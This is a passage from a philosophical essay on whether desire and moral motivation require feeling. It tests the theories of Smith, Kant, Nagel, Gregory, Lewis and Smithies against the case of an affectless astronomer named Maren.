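Many modern Humeans avoid this problem by defining desire without mentioning feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, observes that the now standard picture identifies desire by its role alongside belief, not by any particular feeling. In the best-known formulation of this picture, from Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), a state is someone's motivating reason to do A if and only if, for some B, it consists of a suitably related desire to B and belief that she would B if she did A.

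When her telescope's mirror cracks, Maren orders a new one. Here A is ordering the mirror and B is getting the telescope working again. She wants to get it working and believes that ordering the mirror would do this. Suppose she learns that the manufacturer has closed. She still has the desire, but without the belief she no longer has this reason to place the order, so she looks for another manufacturer. Suppose instead that she has given the telescope to a museum and no longer wants it to work. She may still believe that a new mirror would fix it, but she doesn't order one. The desire and the belief must also be "suitably related" because she could have both and never put them together.

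A motivating reason explains an action but needn't justify it. For example, a thief's desire for a painting and his belief about the alarm explain his burglary.

The definition requires a way to tell desires from beliefs. Smith uses the metaphor of direction of fit, which Bromwich summarises as the idea that beliefs fit the world, whereas the world fits our desires. Smith explains the metaphor in terms of dispositions. Suppose Maren believes that the observatory dome is open and also wants it to be open. When she sees that it is closed, her belief tends to disappear, while her desire tends to persist and disposes her to open the dome. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, and that a goal is a state the world has to change to match. Such a state is a desire, so every motivating reason includes one.

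Smith rejects the idea that a desire is essentially something felt, like an itch. For twenty years, a father may want his children to do well but feel this desire only now and then, perhaps when he thinks about how vulnerable they are, and he still has the desire in between. People can also be wrong about their desires. In another of Smith's examples, a man goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter, but would sincerely deny that he goes there to look at himself. Such mistakes would be hard to explain if a desire were just a feeling.

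Neither example shows that Maren has desires. The father sometimes feels his desire, and the man at the newsstand presumably enjoys his reflection. A philosopher could grant that people don't feel their desires all the time and still hold that every desire includes a disposition to feel something. Smith's definition excludes this requirement. On the action-based theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) attributes to him, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. Maren fits this description as well as any other astronomer does.

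The Humean theory requires a desire behind every action, but when we define desire by its function, an entity that feels nothing can have desires and so can satisfy the theory. The motivation route therefore needs a separate argument for its premise that only an entity that can feel has desires. Even the control system that protects the forest might qualify if it has one state that tracks where the fires are and another that directs the crews until the fires are out, though the first state would have to really be a belief.

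Such a broad definition may count too many things as desires. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and who gets so nervous about this that she serves that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will cause a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers answer that desires are states whose *function* is to produce action. Her belief that she will double fault doesn't have that function, so it isn't a desire, and the definition still doesn't mention feeling. Another answer is to add a disposition to feel pleasure to the definition, which would help to distinguish desires from judgements that something is good, but would also mean that Maren has no desires.

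Smith has moved some way towards this second answer. In his retrospective on *The Moral Problem*, he describes affective and motivational dispositions as together "constitutive of intrinsic desire". He says it is incoherent to be disposed to enjoy imagining something for its own sake and yet not be disposed to bring it about when you believe you can. Maren isn't incoherent in this way, because she isn't disposed to enjoy imagining anything. But if both dispositions are parts of an intrinsic desire, she has at most one part. So the case that she has desires is stronger on Smith's earlier definition than on his later remark.

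### Objections to direction of fit

Some desires don't seem to dispose anyone to do anything. A man can want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in his favour whatever he does. Defenders of the action-based theory can call these wishes rather than desires, or claim that he has a disposition to act that no sensible person would exercise. The first reply is more natural, but then the theory no longer covers everything people ordinarily call wanting.

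Smith's account of belief has a similar difficulty. Many beliefs persist even when the believer sees contrary evidence. And seeing that the dome is closed already seems to involve taking it to be closed, so the account uses something very like a belief to explain what a belief is. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) proposes a normative account of the distinction. Roughly, if the dome is closed, then something is wrong with Maren's belief that it is open, but nothing need be wrong with her desire that it be open. A normative account doesn't require feeling either, but it does require that standards of correctness apply to the entity's states. They obviously apply to Maren's, but it is debatable whether they apply to the control system's.

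Philosophers who think that one state can have both directions of fit pose a bigger threat to the Humean theory. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* calls them "besire" theorists. They hold, for example, that Ines's conviction that the neighbour wronged J. might both represent a fact and move her to do something about it. Smith objects that such a state would be incoherent, because the same perception would tend both to destroy it and to leave it in place.

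This objection seems to rest on a confusion between the content of the belief and the content of the motivation, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, and doesn't want to make racism stop being wrong. Evidence that racism is still common would therefore change neither her belief nor her motivation. Smith can still argue that we don't need such states, since ordinary pairs of beliefs and desires explain action just as well. This argument from simplicity succeeds only if the pairs do explain everything.

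It is also unclear how much Humeans would gain by refuting the besire theorists. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Pettit objected that Smith had neither identified the central issue nor settled it. An opponent can accept that everyone who acts has a desire to do so, but claim that reasoning sometimes creates that desire without relying on an earlier one. J. might want to help *because* he has concluded that he should. To rule this out, a Humean has to explain where desires come from as well as what they do.

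### Desires in the background

People deciding what to do seldom think about their desires. When J. agrees to fit the skylight, he may think only that his neighbour needs it and that he knows how to fit it. If asked for his reason, he would mention the neighbour's need. Many philosophers conclude that motivating reasons are considerations like this one, not states of mind.

Smith and Philip Pettit answered in 1990 that a desire can move someone to act from the background, without his attending to it. On their view, J.'s desire to help people in need and his belief that he can help this one cause him to act, while the neighbour's need is in the foreground because he attends to it when deliberating. Smith accepts that such considerations motivate people, but he thinks they do so only because of the desires and beliefs behind them. He adds that an agent incapable of deliberation still acts,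 with nothing in the foreground, so the background states are the more basic explanation.

This also helps answer the objection that people often do things they don't want to do. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* argues that we sometimes say people lack desires that we know they have. A parent at a dull school concert may say he has no desire to be there, although he very much wants not to let his daughter down.

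If desires can stay in the background, Maren needn't notice hers either. When she says that she went up the mountain because the sky was clear, she is reporting what was in the foreground. We can find the desire behind it by changing the circumstances. On a clear night when the telescope is broken, she stays at home, so clear skies aren't what she wants.

### Sinhababu's richer notion of desire

Critics of the Humean theory worry that it is trivially true if "desire" just means whatever combines with a belief to produce action, and that it may be false if the word means something more substantial. Neil Sinhababu responds by defending a version with more content. He holds that desire is necessary for action, and that no mental state is necessary besides a desire and a means-end belief. He adds that reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from another desire.

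Sinhababu attributes several characteristic effects to desire. It motivates action in proportion to its strength and to the person's confidence that the action will work. It also causes pleasure when we vividly imagine getting what we want or when getting it becomes more likely, and displeasure when getting it becomes less likely. Positive desires bring delight or disappointment, while aversions bring relief or anxiety. Finally, desire directs attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie rather than the grain of the table.

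Sinhababu claims that these effects explain what it is like to act from obligation, which a bare disposition to act can't. Suppose a teacher has promised to return her students' papers tomorrow, and friends invite her to a party tonight. She stays in and grades. If her desire to keep promises was stronger than her desire to go out, that would explain her behaviour, but not why the party seems exciting while the thought of facing her students empty-handed fills her with dread. Sinhababu explains both feelings by saying that she has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking her word. He doesn't need to add a special feeling of obligation, because we already need aversions to explain why people move away from bees.

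Another teacher might stay in without wavering, and feel much less about the grading than about the party she is missing. Sinhababu explains this with Hume's observation that vivid images make passions more violent. In Hume's example, Themistocles had a secret plan to give Athens control of the sea by burning the other Greeks' ships. The Athenians heard only that the plan was advantageous and unjust, and they voted it down unanimously. Sinhababu thinks they might well have chosen differently if they could have pictured the burning ships and the raids that would follow. Similarly, the reliable teacher doesn't dwell on what it would be like to break her promise, so her aversion to breaking it stays calm even while it determines what she does.

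Sinhababu also uses the hedonic side of desire to reply to Stephen Darwall, who holds that reasoning can produce a new desire without an earlier one. Darwall imagines Roberta, a student from a comfortable small town who sees a film about textile workers with lung disease, low wages and brutal employers. Shocked and dismayed, she starts handing out leaflets for a boycott. Sinhababu takes her dismay as evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer, but that this desire had been dormant because nothing in her sheltered life had activated it. He similarly cares a great deal about his mother's safety but rarely thinks about it. A spectator who despised the workers could picture their situation just as clearly and decide to work for the employers.

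An anti-Humean can reply that Roberta's new belief that the workers are being wronged caused both her dismay and her desire to help. Sinhababu answers that his explanation is simpler, because both sides already accept that desires motivate us when we are hungry or thirsty, and only his opponents need a further source of motivation. Simplicity is a reason to prefer his explanation if the two fit the case equally well, but someone who thinks that Roberta's dismay is her way of recognising an injustice won't agree that they do.

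Maren directs her attention and acts as Sinhababu's theory predicts, but she has none of the feelings. He presents the theory as a truth about human psychology and thinks other kinds of agent might work differently, so she isn't a counterexample. His argument also doesn't show that she has no desires, because he adds the hedonic side to explain people's feelings, and she has none to explain. But she can't show dismay like Roberta's or distress like that of Milgram's subjects, so a Humean would have to infer her desires from what she notices, what she gives up, and what she does when a plan fails.

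## Whether judgement or duty can move an agent without feeling

The best-known example of someone who helps others without sympathy comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant describes a kind man who helps others simply because he delights in their contentment. Kant thinks the man deserves praise, but that his kindness has no moral worth because he is only following an inclination. Then grief clouds the man's mind, and other people's distress stops touching him. He tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps them from duty alone, and Kant claims that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant adds a second man, who is honest but cold by temperament, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently. He too can help from duty, and this gives him a higher worth than natural warmth could.

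Kant argues that an inclination agrees with duty only by luck. Barbara Herman illustrates this with a person who sees a stranger struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy alone would prompt her to help, even if the stranger were stealing a painting. Someone who cared about acting rightly would first wonder what the load was.

Kant's two men lack sympathy, but they still have other feelings. The first is overwhelmed by grief, and the second has sufferings to bear. Kant also thinks that anyone who acts from duty has a special feeling, which he calls respect.

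### Respect as a feeling that reason produces

Kant defines duty as the necessity of acting from respect for the moral law. He foresees the complaint that "respect" is just an obscure feeling. He accepts that it is a feeling, but argues that reason produces it, whereas inclination and fear arise when something affects us from outside. Respect results from recognising that the law binds us, so it can't be the reason why the law binds us.

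In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that people tend to treat their own wishes as if they were laws for everyone, which he calls self-conceit. Comparing themselves with the moral law humbles them, which is painful. But because self-conceit was an obstacle to acting on the law, weakening it helps the law to move them. Respect is the positive side of this humiliation. For example, when Kant meets a humble, plain man more upright than himself, Kant's mind bows whether he likes it or not, however high he holds his head.

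It is hard to see how the pain we feel when the moral law humbles our self-conceit could move us to act. Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, compares a driver who wants to speed but sees a police officer and slows down. The driver may be annoyed at having to hold back, but he has already decided to slow down, so his annoyance can't explain the decision. The pain of humbled self-conceit might also come too late to explain why we act. Among Kant's interpreters, intellectualists think that recognising the law moves us and the feeling only accompanies it, while affectivists think the feeling helps to move us.

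The intellectualist reading seems to allow Maren to recognise a duty and act on it without feeling respect, but Kant says that this feeling is inseparable from the thought of the moral law in every finite rational being. He exempts only a supreme being, or any other being free from all sensibility, because nothing in such a being resists the law. Maren might seem to be exempt too, since Kant holds that all inclination rests on feeling. Yet her aim of studying galaxies could conflict with her duties, for instance if a colleague needed the telescope more than she did. Something would have to make her put duty first, and respect is the only thing Kant names that does this in finite beings.

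Kant's other writings make feeling look even more necessary. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, he says that pleasure or pain always accompanies desire or aversion. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he describes every choice as passing from the thought of a possible action, through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, to the deed. He defines moral feeling there as the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure just from being aware that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty. He argues that nobody can have a duty to acquire this capacity, because without it nobody would be conscious of having duties, and that a person who lacked it entirely would be "morally dead".

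Chalmers quotes a passage from Kant's lectures about beings that are nearly the same as Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans. Kant says that if all rational beings lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, then however much they knew, "they would cognize all objects without being moved by them". This is surprisingly close to Hume's view. The passage comes from notes on lectures Kant gave before he wrote the *Groundwork*, so it may not be his final view, but it agrees with what he later wrote about choice.

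So Kant's dutiful man is not a precedent for Maren. Kant thinks that feeling doesn't have to come *before* the judgement that moves us, but it might still have to come at some point. He also gives his readers some reason to doubt that it does. In a passage of the *Groundwork* that Ware quotes, he says that reason must be able to produce pleasure in doing one's duty, and that nobody can understand how a mere thought could do this. If a thought can produce pleasure in a way we can't explain, then our inability to explain how a thought could produce action directly doesn't show that it can't.

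### Desires that come from reasoning

In Thomas Nagel's view, judgement comes first and feeling has no special role. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at for a reason. If you want to go to the shop because you noticed that the cupboard is empty, that desire is motivated.

Nagel grants the Humean that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what she is doing, but he thinks that in some cases this is true only because a consideration has already moved her. Suppose Maren buys a thick coat in July because she will be working on the mountain in January. She wants to be warm in January, but on Nagel's view she wants this because she sees that she will need to be warm, and we don't have to suppose that an earlier desire about her future made this fact matter to her. Prudence,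 as he explains it, depends on regarding the present as one time among others that are equally real, and altruism depends on regarding oneself in the same way, as one person among others. If her own cold hands would give Maren a reason to fetch gloves, then a student's cold hands give her a reason to lend him a pair.

Humeans answer that motivated desires can be traced back to unmotivated ones. The desire to go to the shop comes from hunger, and the desire for a coat presumably comes from a general concern for one's own comfort. Nagel thinks philosophers posit this general concern only because their theory requires it. The disagreement resembles the one over Roberta and the textile workers, in which each side could fit the case into its own theory.

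Maren could be motivated without feeling even if Nagel is wrong. Unmotivated desires such as hunger and thirst are the ones most closely tied to feeling, and she may have none like them. If Nagel is right, she could reach all her desires by reasoning. If the Humean is right, her reasoning has to start from a desire she didn't reason her way to, such as a basic aim of understanding things. But if desires are just dispositions to pursue goals, that starting point needn't involve feeling any more than the later steps do.

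### The amoralist

Motivational internalists think that a sincere judgement that an act is right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, though temptation or laziness may outweigh that motivation. Externalists deny that the judgement necessarily motivates, but they can accept that it is able to.

The test case is the amoralist, who agrees that an act is wrong but doesn't care. Suppose a landlord is well read in moral philosophy. He says it is wrong to keep his tenants' deposits, explains why, argues that other landlords are wrong to do the same, and keeps the deposits without any inner struggle. David Brink and other externalists think such a person is possible. Internalists reply that he uses "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, meaning roughly "what other people call wrong".

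Michael Smith supports this reply with the example of a person, blind from birth, who uses colour words reliably with the help of a machine. People who deny that she has mastered those words do so because they think mastery requires the capacity for visual experience, not because they doubt her reliability. So the amoralist's accuracy in classifying acts doesn't by itself show that he makes genuine moral judgements. This is a fair reply to an argument from accuracy alone, but the landlord also gives reasons and changes his verdict when someone shows him a relevant difference between two cases. Unless caring is part of understanding, which is the point at issue, it is hard to say what else he would have to understand to mean "wrong" in the ordinary sense.

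Smith's own internalism is weaker because it makes an exception for irrational people. On his view, the landlord could exist but would be irrational. Externalists find it implausible to call the landlord irrational when he is prudent, consistent and content with his life. Some philosophers think that certain patients with brain injuries are real amoralists. If they are right about what those patients judge, the stronger kind of internalism is false.

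Maren's judgements move her, unlike the landlord's. An externalist can say that she wants to act rightly, that he doesn't, and that neither is confused. An internalist can count her as a model case, since her motivation matches her judgements. She is a problem only for an internalist who also thinks all motivation involves feeling. That person has to say that she isn't really motivated and so isn't really judging, although she is more reliable than most people who feel guilty. It would be much simpler to give up the view that all motivation involves feeling.

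### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Internalism conflicts with the Humean theory if moral judgements are beliefs. The difficulty lies in holding all of these claims together:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Moral judgements can move us to act.
3. Only desires can move us to act.

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, accepts all three. He holds that wanting to do something is just believing that you have a reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in its favour. The reason needn't be moral. If you want to read a novel, for example, you believe there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it would be fun. On this view, moral judgements can move us because some beliefs are desires.

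Gregory argues that this explains why evidence can change what people want. If a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather rather than searching your mind for a longing. You may also lose a desire when someone shows you that your reasons for it were bad.

Gregory separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry and not want food, and a guest may want to eat out of politeness without being hungry. Gregory treats the feeling as something that people normally take to be a reason for eating. This gives him a reply to the apparent counterexample of hunger, which feels like something and comes whatever we believe. On his account, Maren could want lunch because she needs energy for the night's work, without a hollow feeling in her stomach.

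Another objection is that people often see good reasons to do something and don't do it. Gregory's example is Sally, who knows that she should give up smoking and carries on. He answers that she does want to stop, which is why she finds her situation frustrating, but that her desire fails to move her. On his view, desires can produce motivation but don't always do so, just as beer doesn't always make people drunk. He gives the same answer about people with depression. The answer also applies to Maren's choice of science. She believes that she has reasons to study marine life as well as galaxies, so on this view she wants to do both, although only one of these desires moves her to act.

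McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, notes that on Gregory's account a desire may come with a feeling but doesn't need one. If Gregory is right, the motivation route fails, because it claims that only an entity that can feel has desires. But his account is stricter than the functional definition in one respect. To have a desire, the system that protects the forest would need beliefs about what counts in favour of sending out the crews, and it is doubtful that it has any.

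McCormack objects that Gregory makes desires too responsive to evidence. People can reason themselves out of wanting a third cup of coffee, but some desires persist even after the person realizes there is no good reason for them. McCormack proposes instead that a desire resembles a perception in which something *appears* good, and that an affective capacity to discriminate value produces these appearances. New evidence can change them indirectly by changing how we represent the situation. This explains stubborn desires better, since some appearances survive contrary beliefs. It would also mean that Maren has no desires if she lacks the capacity. But many ordinary wants, such as Gregory's example of wanting to tie one's shoelaces, don't seem to involve an affective appearance of value, and McCormack has to find one even there.

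### Lewis's result

David Lewis raised a more technical objection to identifying desire with belief about the good. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), he argued that the identification conflicts with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational belief and choice. For any proposition A, let A° be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. Let C(A°) be the agent's confidence in A°, from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how strongly she desires A. The identification then becomes an equation:

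V(A) = C(A°)

The theory is that wanting something *is* believing that it would be good. So if you are 70 per cent sure that a new bridge would be good, you want the bridge to degree 0.7, and the two numbers must stay equal as you learn more.

Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. V(A) is the average value of the outcomes in which A is true, weighted by their probability given A. Outcomes in which A is false therefore don't affect V(A), but they can affect C(A°), which causes the trouble.

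Suppose a committee is considering a plan for a second telescope dome. Maren has no idea whether the committee will approve it or whether approval would be good, and she thinks the two questions are independent, so she gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4. Approval has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Then a colleague tells her that the committee never rejects a plan that it would be good to approve. That rules out one possibility and leaves the other three equally likely.

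| | Before the news | After the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, and approval is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Approved, and approval isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rejected, though approval would be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Rejected, and approval wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Confidence that approval would be good, C(A°) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Desire for approval, V(A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Her confidence that approval would be good has fallen to 1/3. But if she supposes that the committee approves the plan, the probability that approval is good is still 1/2, so she would welcome news of approval as much as before. The equation that held in the morning therefore no longer holds in the afternoon, although she has made no mistake. In general, it requires A and A° to be probabilistically independent, and ordinary learning can make them dependent.

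Huw Price replied in 1989 that the relevant belief is conditional. When you ask whether you want the dome, you imagine the committee approving it and ask whether that would be good. So the equation should be V(A) = C(A°|A), where C(A°|A) is your confidence in A° supposing that A is true. In the example, both sides stay at 1/2.

Lewis answered in 1996 that this amounts to a different theory. Let A describe a possible world completely. If we suppose that this world is the actual one, A° is either true or false, so the conditional confidence is 1 or 0 for everyone. All rational agents must then desire exactly the same complete worlds, and their beliefs matter only because they don't know which world they are in. A realist about value might welcome that, but it implies that two rational people who agree about every other fact cannot disagree about what is good.

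Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit offer another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). Lewis assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. But "it is raining here" expresses different propositions as you travel, and "approval would be good" might express different propositions as Maren's state of mind changes. The confidence that fell to 1/3 would then be confidence in the old proposition, and the equation could hold for the new one. Hájek and Pettit point out that several theories of value make goodness depend on the agent's state of mind. Their reply won't help anyone who thinks the dome's goodness is independent of what Maren believes.

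Gregory leaves Lewis's objection aside. Since he thinks that reasons vary in strength, he might match a desire's strength to that of the supposed reason rather than to the agent's confidence. That alone wouldn't solve the problem, because an expected degree of goodness can also change when someone rules out an outcome in which A is false.

If Lewis is right, Maren's beliefs about what is good can't be her desires, but they might still cause her desires. She would need desires as well as beliefs to act, as Humeans hold, but Lewis's proof doesn't require those desires to feel like anything.

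### The motive of duty and its critics

Even if duty can move Maren, her acts might be worth less than those of a warmer person. Michael Stocker gives the standard example in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976). You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when a friend visits you again. You tell him how kind he is, and he says he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty until you realise he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he couldn't think of anyone who needed cheering up more. Most people would then find the visit less welcome.

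Two things may be wrong with the visit. The visitor may not enjoy your company or mind that you are ill, and Maren would share this defect. He would also have visited anyone else who met the same description, a defect that has nothing to do with feeling. Maren could avoid this second defect by making your recovery one of her particular aims. She would then come even on days when a stranger down the corridor needed company more, and she would remember which book you were halfway through. She would be visiting because of you, but she wouldn't be glad to see you. A patient might reasonably want both the particular aim and the gladness, and one who wants the gladness will be disappointed in Maren even if her motive is faultless.

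Smith turned a similar complaint into an argument against externalism. Suppose that you have always meant to vote for one party, and a friend convinces you that it would be right to vote for another. If you are a good person, your motivation changes with your judgement. An internalist can explain this by saying that the new judgement directly produces a new desire to support the second party. An externalist has to say that you already wanted to do what is right, whatever that is, and now want to vote differently as a means to that. Smith thinks this gives good people the wrong motive, because they care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends. He calls it a "fetish" to care about these things only because they are right. Bernard Williams made a related point about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if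 he is moved by the thought that she is his wife *and* that morality permits him to save his wife.

But wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, isn't always a fetish. Someone unsure whether to tell a dying friend the truth may want to do the right thing before she knows what it is, and this seems admirable. The motive is also useful when more direct concerns fail or mislead. Hallvard Lillehammer considers a father who learns that his son is a murderer. If the father wants to hide his son out of love, he may go to the police only because he thinks hiding him would be wrong. Kant's grieving man needs the motive for a similar reason. Svavarsdóttir adds that a desire to be moral can *cause* a person to care about something for its own sake. The convinced voter might start out wanting to do right and come to care directly about the new party's aims.

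Smith's charge therefore applies to someone who has only this motive. Whether it applies to Maren depends on what else she cares about. If she keeps a promise to J. partly because J. is relying on her, her wish to act rightly can be a backup motive.

### Huckleberry Finn's good deed

Nomy Arpaly thinks that an act can have moral worth even when the agent believes it is wrong. Her example in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) is Huckleberry Finn's failure to hand Jim over. On her reading, Huck protects Jim because he has come to see him, during their journey, as a person who hopes, jokes and worries about his family, and not merely out of squeamishness or on a lucky whim. Jim's humanity also makes it right to protect him, so Huck is acting for the reasons that make his act right, although he couldn't say so. Arpaly holds that moral worth consists in acting for such reasons.

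Kant would disagree, since Huck is following an inclination that goes against his idea of duty. Paulina Sliwa gives a modern version of this objection. She holds that a morally worthy act must express knowledge that the act is right, because otherwise the agent gets it right partly by accident. Huck's sympathy might have led him to help the thief at the museum just as readily. Arpaly can answer that Huck isn't responding to just anyone's difficulties, and that if Jim's humanity moves him, it is no accident that he protects Jim. This answer is convincing if Huck's response really is that selective.

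Neither view makes feeling a requirement for moral worth itself. Maren can know that an act is right and do it for that reason, which should satisfy Sliwa. She can also act because Jim is a person, which should satisfy Arpaly, although Arpaly expects deep moral concern to show in a person's emotions and attention as well as in her conduct. Maren's case is harder if, like Huck, she has learned bad principles. She has no feelings to counteract them, so she would need some other state, perhaps a desire for Jim's safety that grew during the journey without her noticing. This is possible if desires can influence action unnoticed, but people who reason as carefully as she does may also be good at reasoning themselves out of such desires.

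### Moved by a need or only by a rule

Maren can make meeting another person's need her goal, although one might suspect that without sympathy the need is just information to her and she can only follow a rule about helping. Suppose that J. falls off a ladder and breaks his arm, and she drives him to the clinic but finds it closed. If she is only following the rule "drive injured neighbours to the clinic", she has complied and can go home. If J.'s need for treatment moves her, she will drive on to the next town or telephone a doctor. She will also stop as soon as a passing surgeon takes over, since J. no longer needs her. She pursued a goal in this flexible way earlier, when she looked for another manufacturer for her telescope mirror, and getting J.'s arm set can be her goal in the same sense.

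A critic could reply that she is now following a better rule, "see to it that injured people get treatment". She may be, but following that rule means making J.'s recovery her aim, and someone with that aim is responding to his need. Kant understands the duty of beneficence this way. He says we have to make other people's happiness one of our own ends, because a person could avoid using others merely as means and still be indifferent to them.

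Maren also doesn't need to start from a rule. On Nagel's view, she can go straight from "his arm is broken" to "I should get him to a doctor", with J.'s pain as her reason. Chalmers likewise says that philosophical Vulcans might have the goal of helping those around them. Smithies would object that without affect she has no justifying reason to pursue that goal. Even if he is right that nothing justifies her drive to the clinic, J.'s need could still explain it.

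Sympathy also contributes less to helping than the suspicion implies. If J.'s groans distress you, you can end your distress by setting his arm or by walking out of earshot. You help him only if you also want *him* to be better off, and Maren has that aim. Sympathy does help people notice need sooner. A sympathetic neighbour notices J. wince before he mentions his arm, while Maren must have learned what a wince means and be looking for it.

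Kant thought that someone who often does good, and sees it succeed, eventually comes to love the people he has helped. Practice could make Maren quicker, but it would not lead her to love anyone if love is a feeling, as Kant says it is. After twenty years of driving her neighbours to the clinic, she would know all their ailments and go out of her way for each of them, still without loving them.

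## Whether wanting something requires feeling

Maren has driven her neighbours to the clinic for twenty years without loving any of them. We would naturally say that she wants them to get better. But the argument from motivation, which concludes that she values nothing, assumes that only an entity that can feel has desires. If that premise is true, she doesn't want her neighbours to get better, and she doesn't want anything else either.

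Wanting something usually has several effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself some, she finds the thought of it pleasant, her mind keeps going back to it, and tea seems like a good idea to her. Maren, on a cloudy evening, checks the forecast, keeps thinking about the sky and judges that a clear night would be good, but the thought of one gives her no pleasure. Theories of desire disagree about which of these effects, if any, is essential to wanting.

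### Dispositions to act

On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This makes a stutter a desire, since a woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering. Most defenders of the theory therefore add belief, as Michael Smith does in his functional account:

- To desire that p is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about that p.

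The woman doesn't look for new ways to stutter when the old ones fail, so she has no desire to stutter. Maren does have desires by this definition, since she searched for a new telescope mirror.

Galen Strawson invented the Weather Watchers to show that desire doesn't require any disposition to act. These intelligent, sentient creatures are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have emotions and desires, but they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour and aren't disposed to behave. One could reply that they act mentally. Chalmers considers a more extreme version of them, without affect, and suggests that such creatures might still want to think about the weather. But Strawson's creatures are supposed to want sunshine itself, which is different from wanting to think about it.

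Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, adds a case based on David Lewis's idea of mad pain. A man holds his hand over a flame and feels the same pain you would, and finds it just as unpleasant. Because of abnormal wiring, the unpleasantness makes him keep his hand there. According to the action-based theory, he wants the pain to continue. Smithies thinks it more plausible that he wants it to stop but can't act on this desire.

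These cases suggest that someone can want a thing without being disposed to pursue it. They don't show much about Maren, who is disposed to pursue things but feels nothing. Even if a feeling can amount to a desire without leading to action, that doesn't show that every desire requires a feeling.

Warren Quinn's radio case bears on her more directly. Quinn imagines a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though not in order to hear anything. Smithies stipulates that this isn't a reflex. The man will press a button if he believes it will turn on a radio, but not if he believes someone has wired it to explosives. He fits the action-based definition perfectly, yet it sounds odd to say that he wants the radios on. Quinn wasn't sure whether the man's state was a desire, but he was sure that it gave the man no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so had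 no downside.

### Dispositions to feel pleasure

The man doesn't enjoy turning on radios, and he takes no pleasure in the thought of it. Strawson thinks that this kind of pleasure is more central to desire than action is. Smithies states Strawson's theory as follows:

- To desire that p is to feel, or to be disposed to feel, pleased when you believe that p, or displeased when you believe that not-p.

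The Weather Watchers meet this condition if sunshine pleases them. Strawson contrasts them with the Aldebaranians, who have no affect. Their inner states combine with information about their surroundings to make them move in apparently goal-directed ways. On his theory, neither these states nor Maren's are desires.

People sometimes get what they wanted and feel nothing. Smithies describes Barbara, who is watching a match in a bar and doesn't know she is depressed. She asks the bartender not to change the channel because she hopes to start enjoying the game, but she feels nothing when he agrees. Smithies thinks her depression hides her disposition to feel pleased without removing it, so Strawson's theory can allow that she wants to watch. Jahn and Beck, however, think Barak's depression did remove some of his dispositions. If they are right and Barbara is like him, she is a counterexample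 to Strawson's theory.

Smithies thinks another of his cases is more damaging to Strawson's theory. Charlotte once saw a strange sport called bossaball on television and wants to see it again, but what attracts her is not knowing whether she ever will. If she learned that she would, she would lose interest, and the same would happen if she learned that she wouldn't. She therefore has no disposition to feel pleased on learning that she will get her wish, because by then it would no longer be her wish. Smithies concludes that the theory should be about imagining rather than believing:

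- To desire that p is to be pleased by p when you imagine it, or displeased by its absence when you imagine that, or at least to be disposed to react in one of these ways.

On the revised theory, Charlotte wants to watch bossaball because she enjoys the thought of watching it. The pleasure has to be in what she imagines. If a quirk of the brain gave you a pleasant tingle in your toes whenever you imagined rain, that wouldn't make you want rain. The theory also explains why unrequited love is bittersweet. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena enjoys imagining that Demetrius loves her and is pained to know that he doesn't.

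Smithies argues that his theory explains how we know our own desires. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel. If a desire were only a disposition to act, he thinks, you would have to infer it from evidence about yourself or rely on an inner mechanism to detect it, and he doubts that such a mechanism could justify your belief merely by being reliable. But we seem able to know what we want without examining our feelings. In Gregory's example of the spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want to go by thinking about China. Maren can decide in the same way whether she wants to spend the winter at a different observatory, by considering the skies and instruments there. Once she has made up her mind, she knows what she wants.

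The theory might also seem to attribute too many desires to us. For example, a man may enjoy imagining that he has left his job and family to live alone in the woods. Smithies answers, plausibly enough, that the man probably does have some desire to live there, but a much stronger one to stay.

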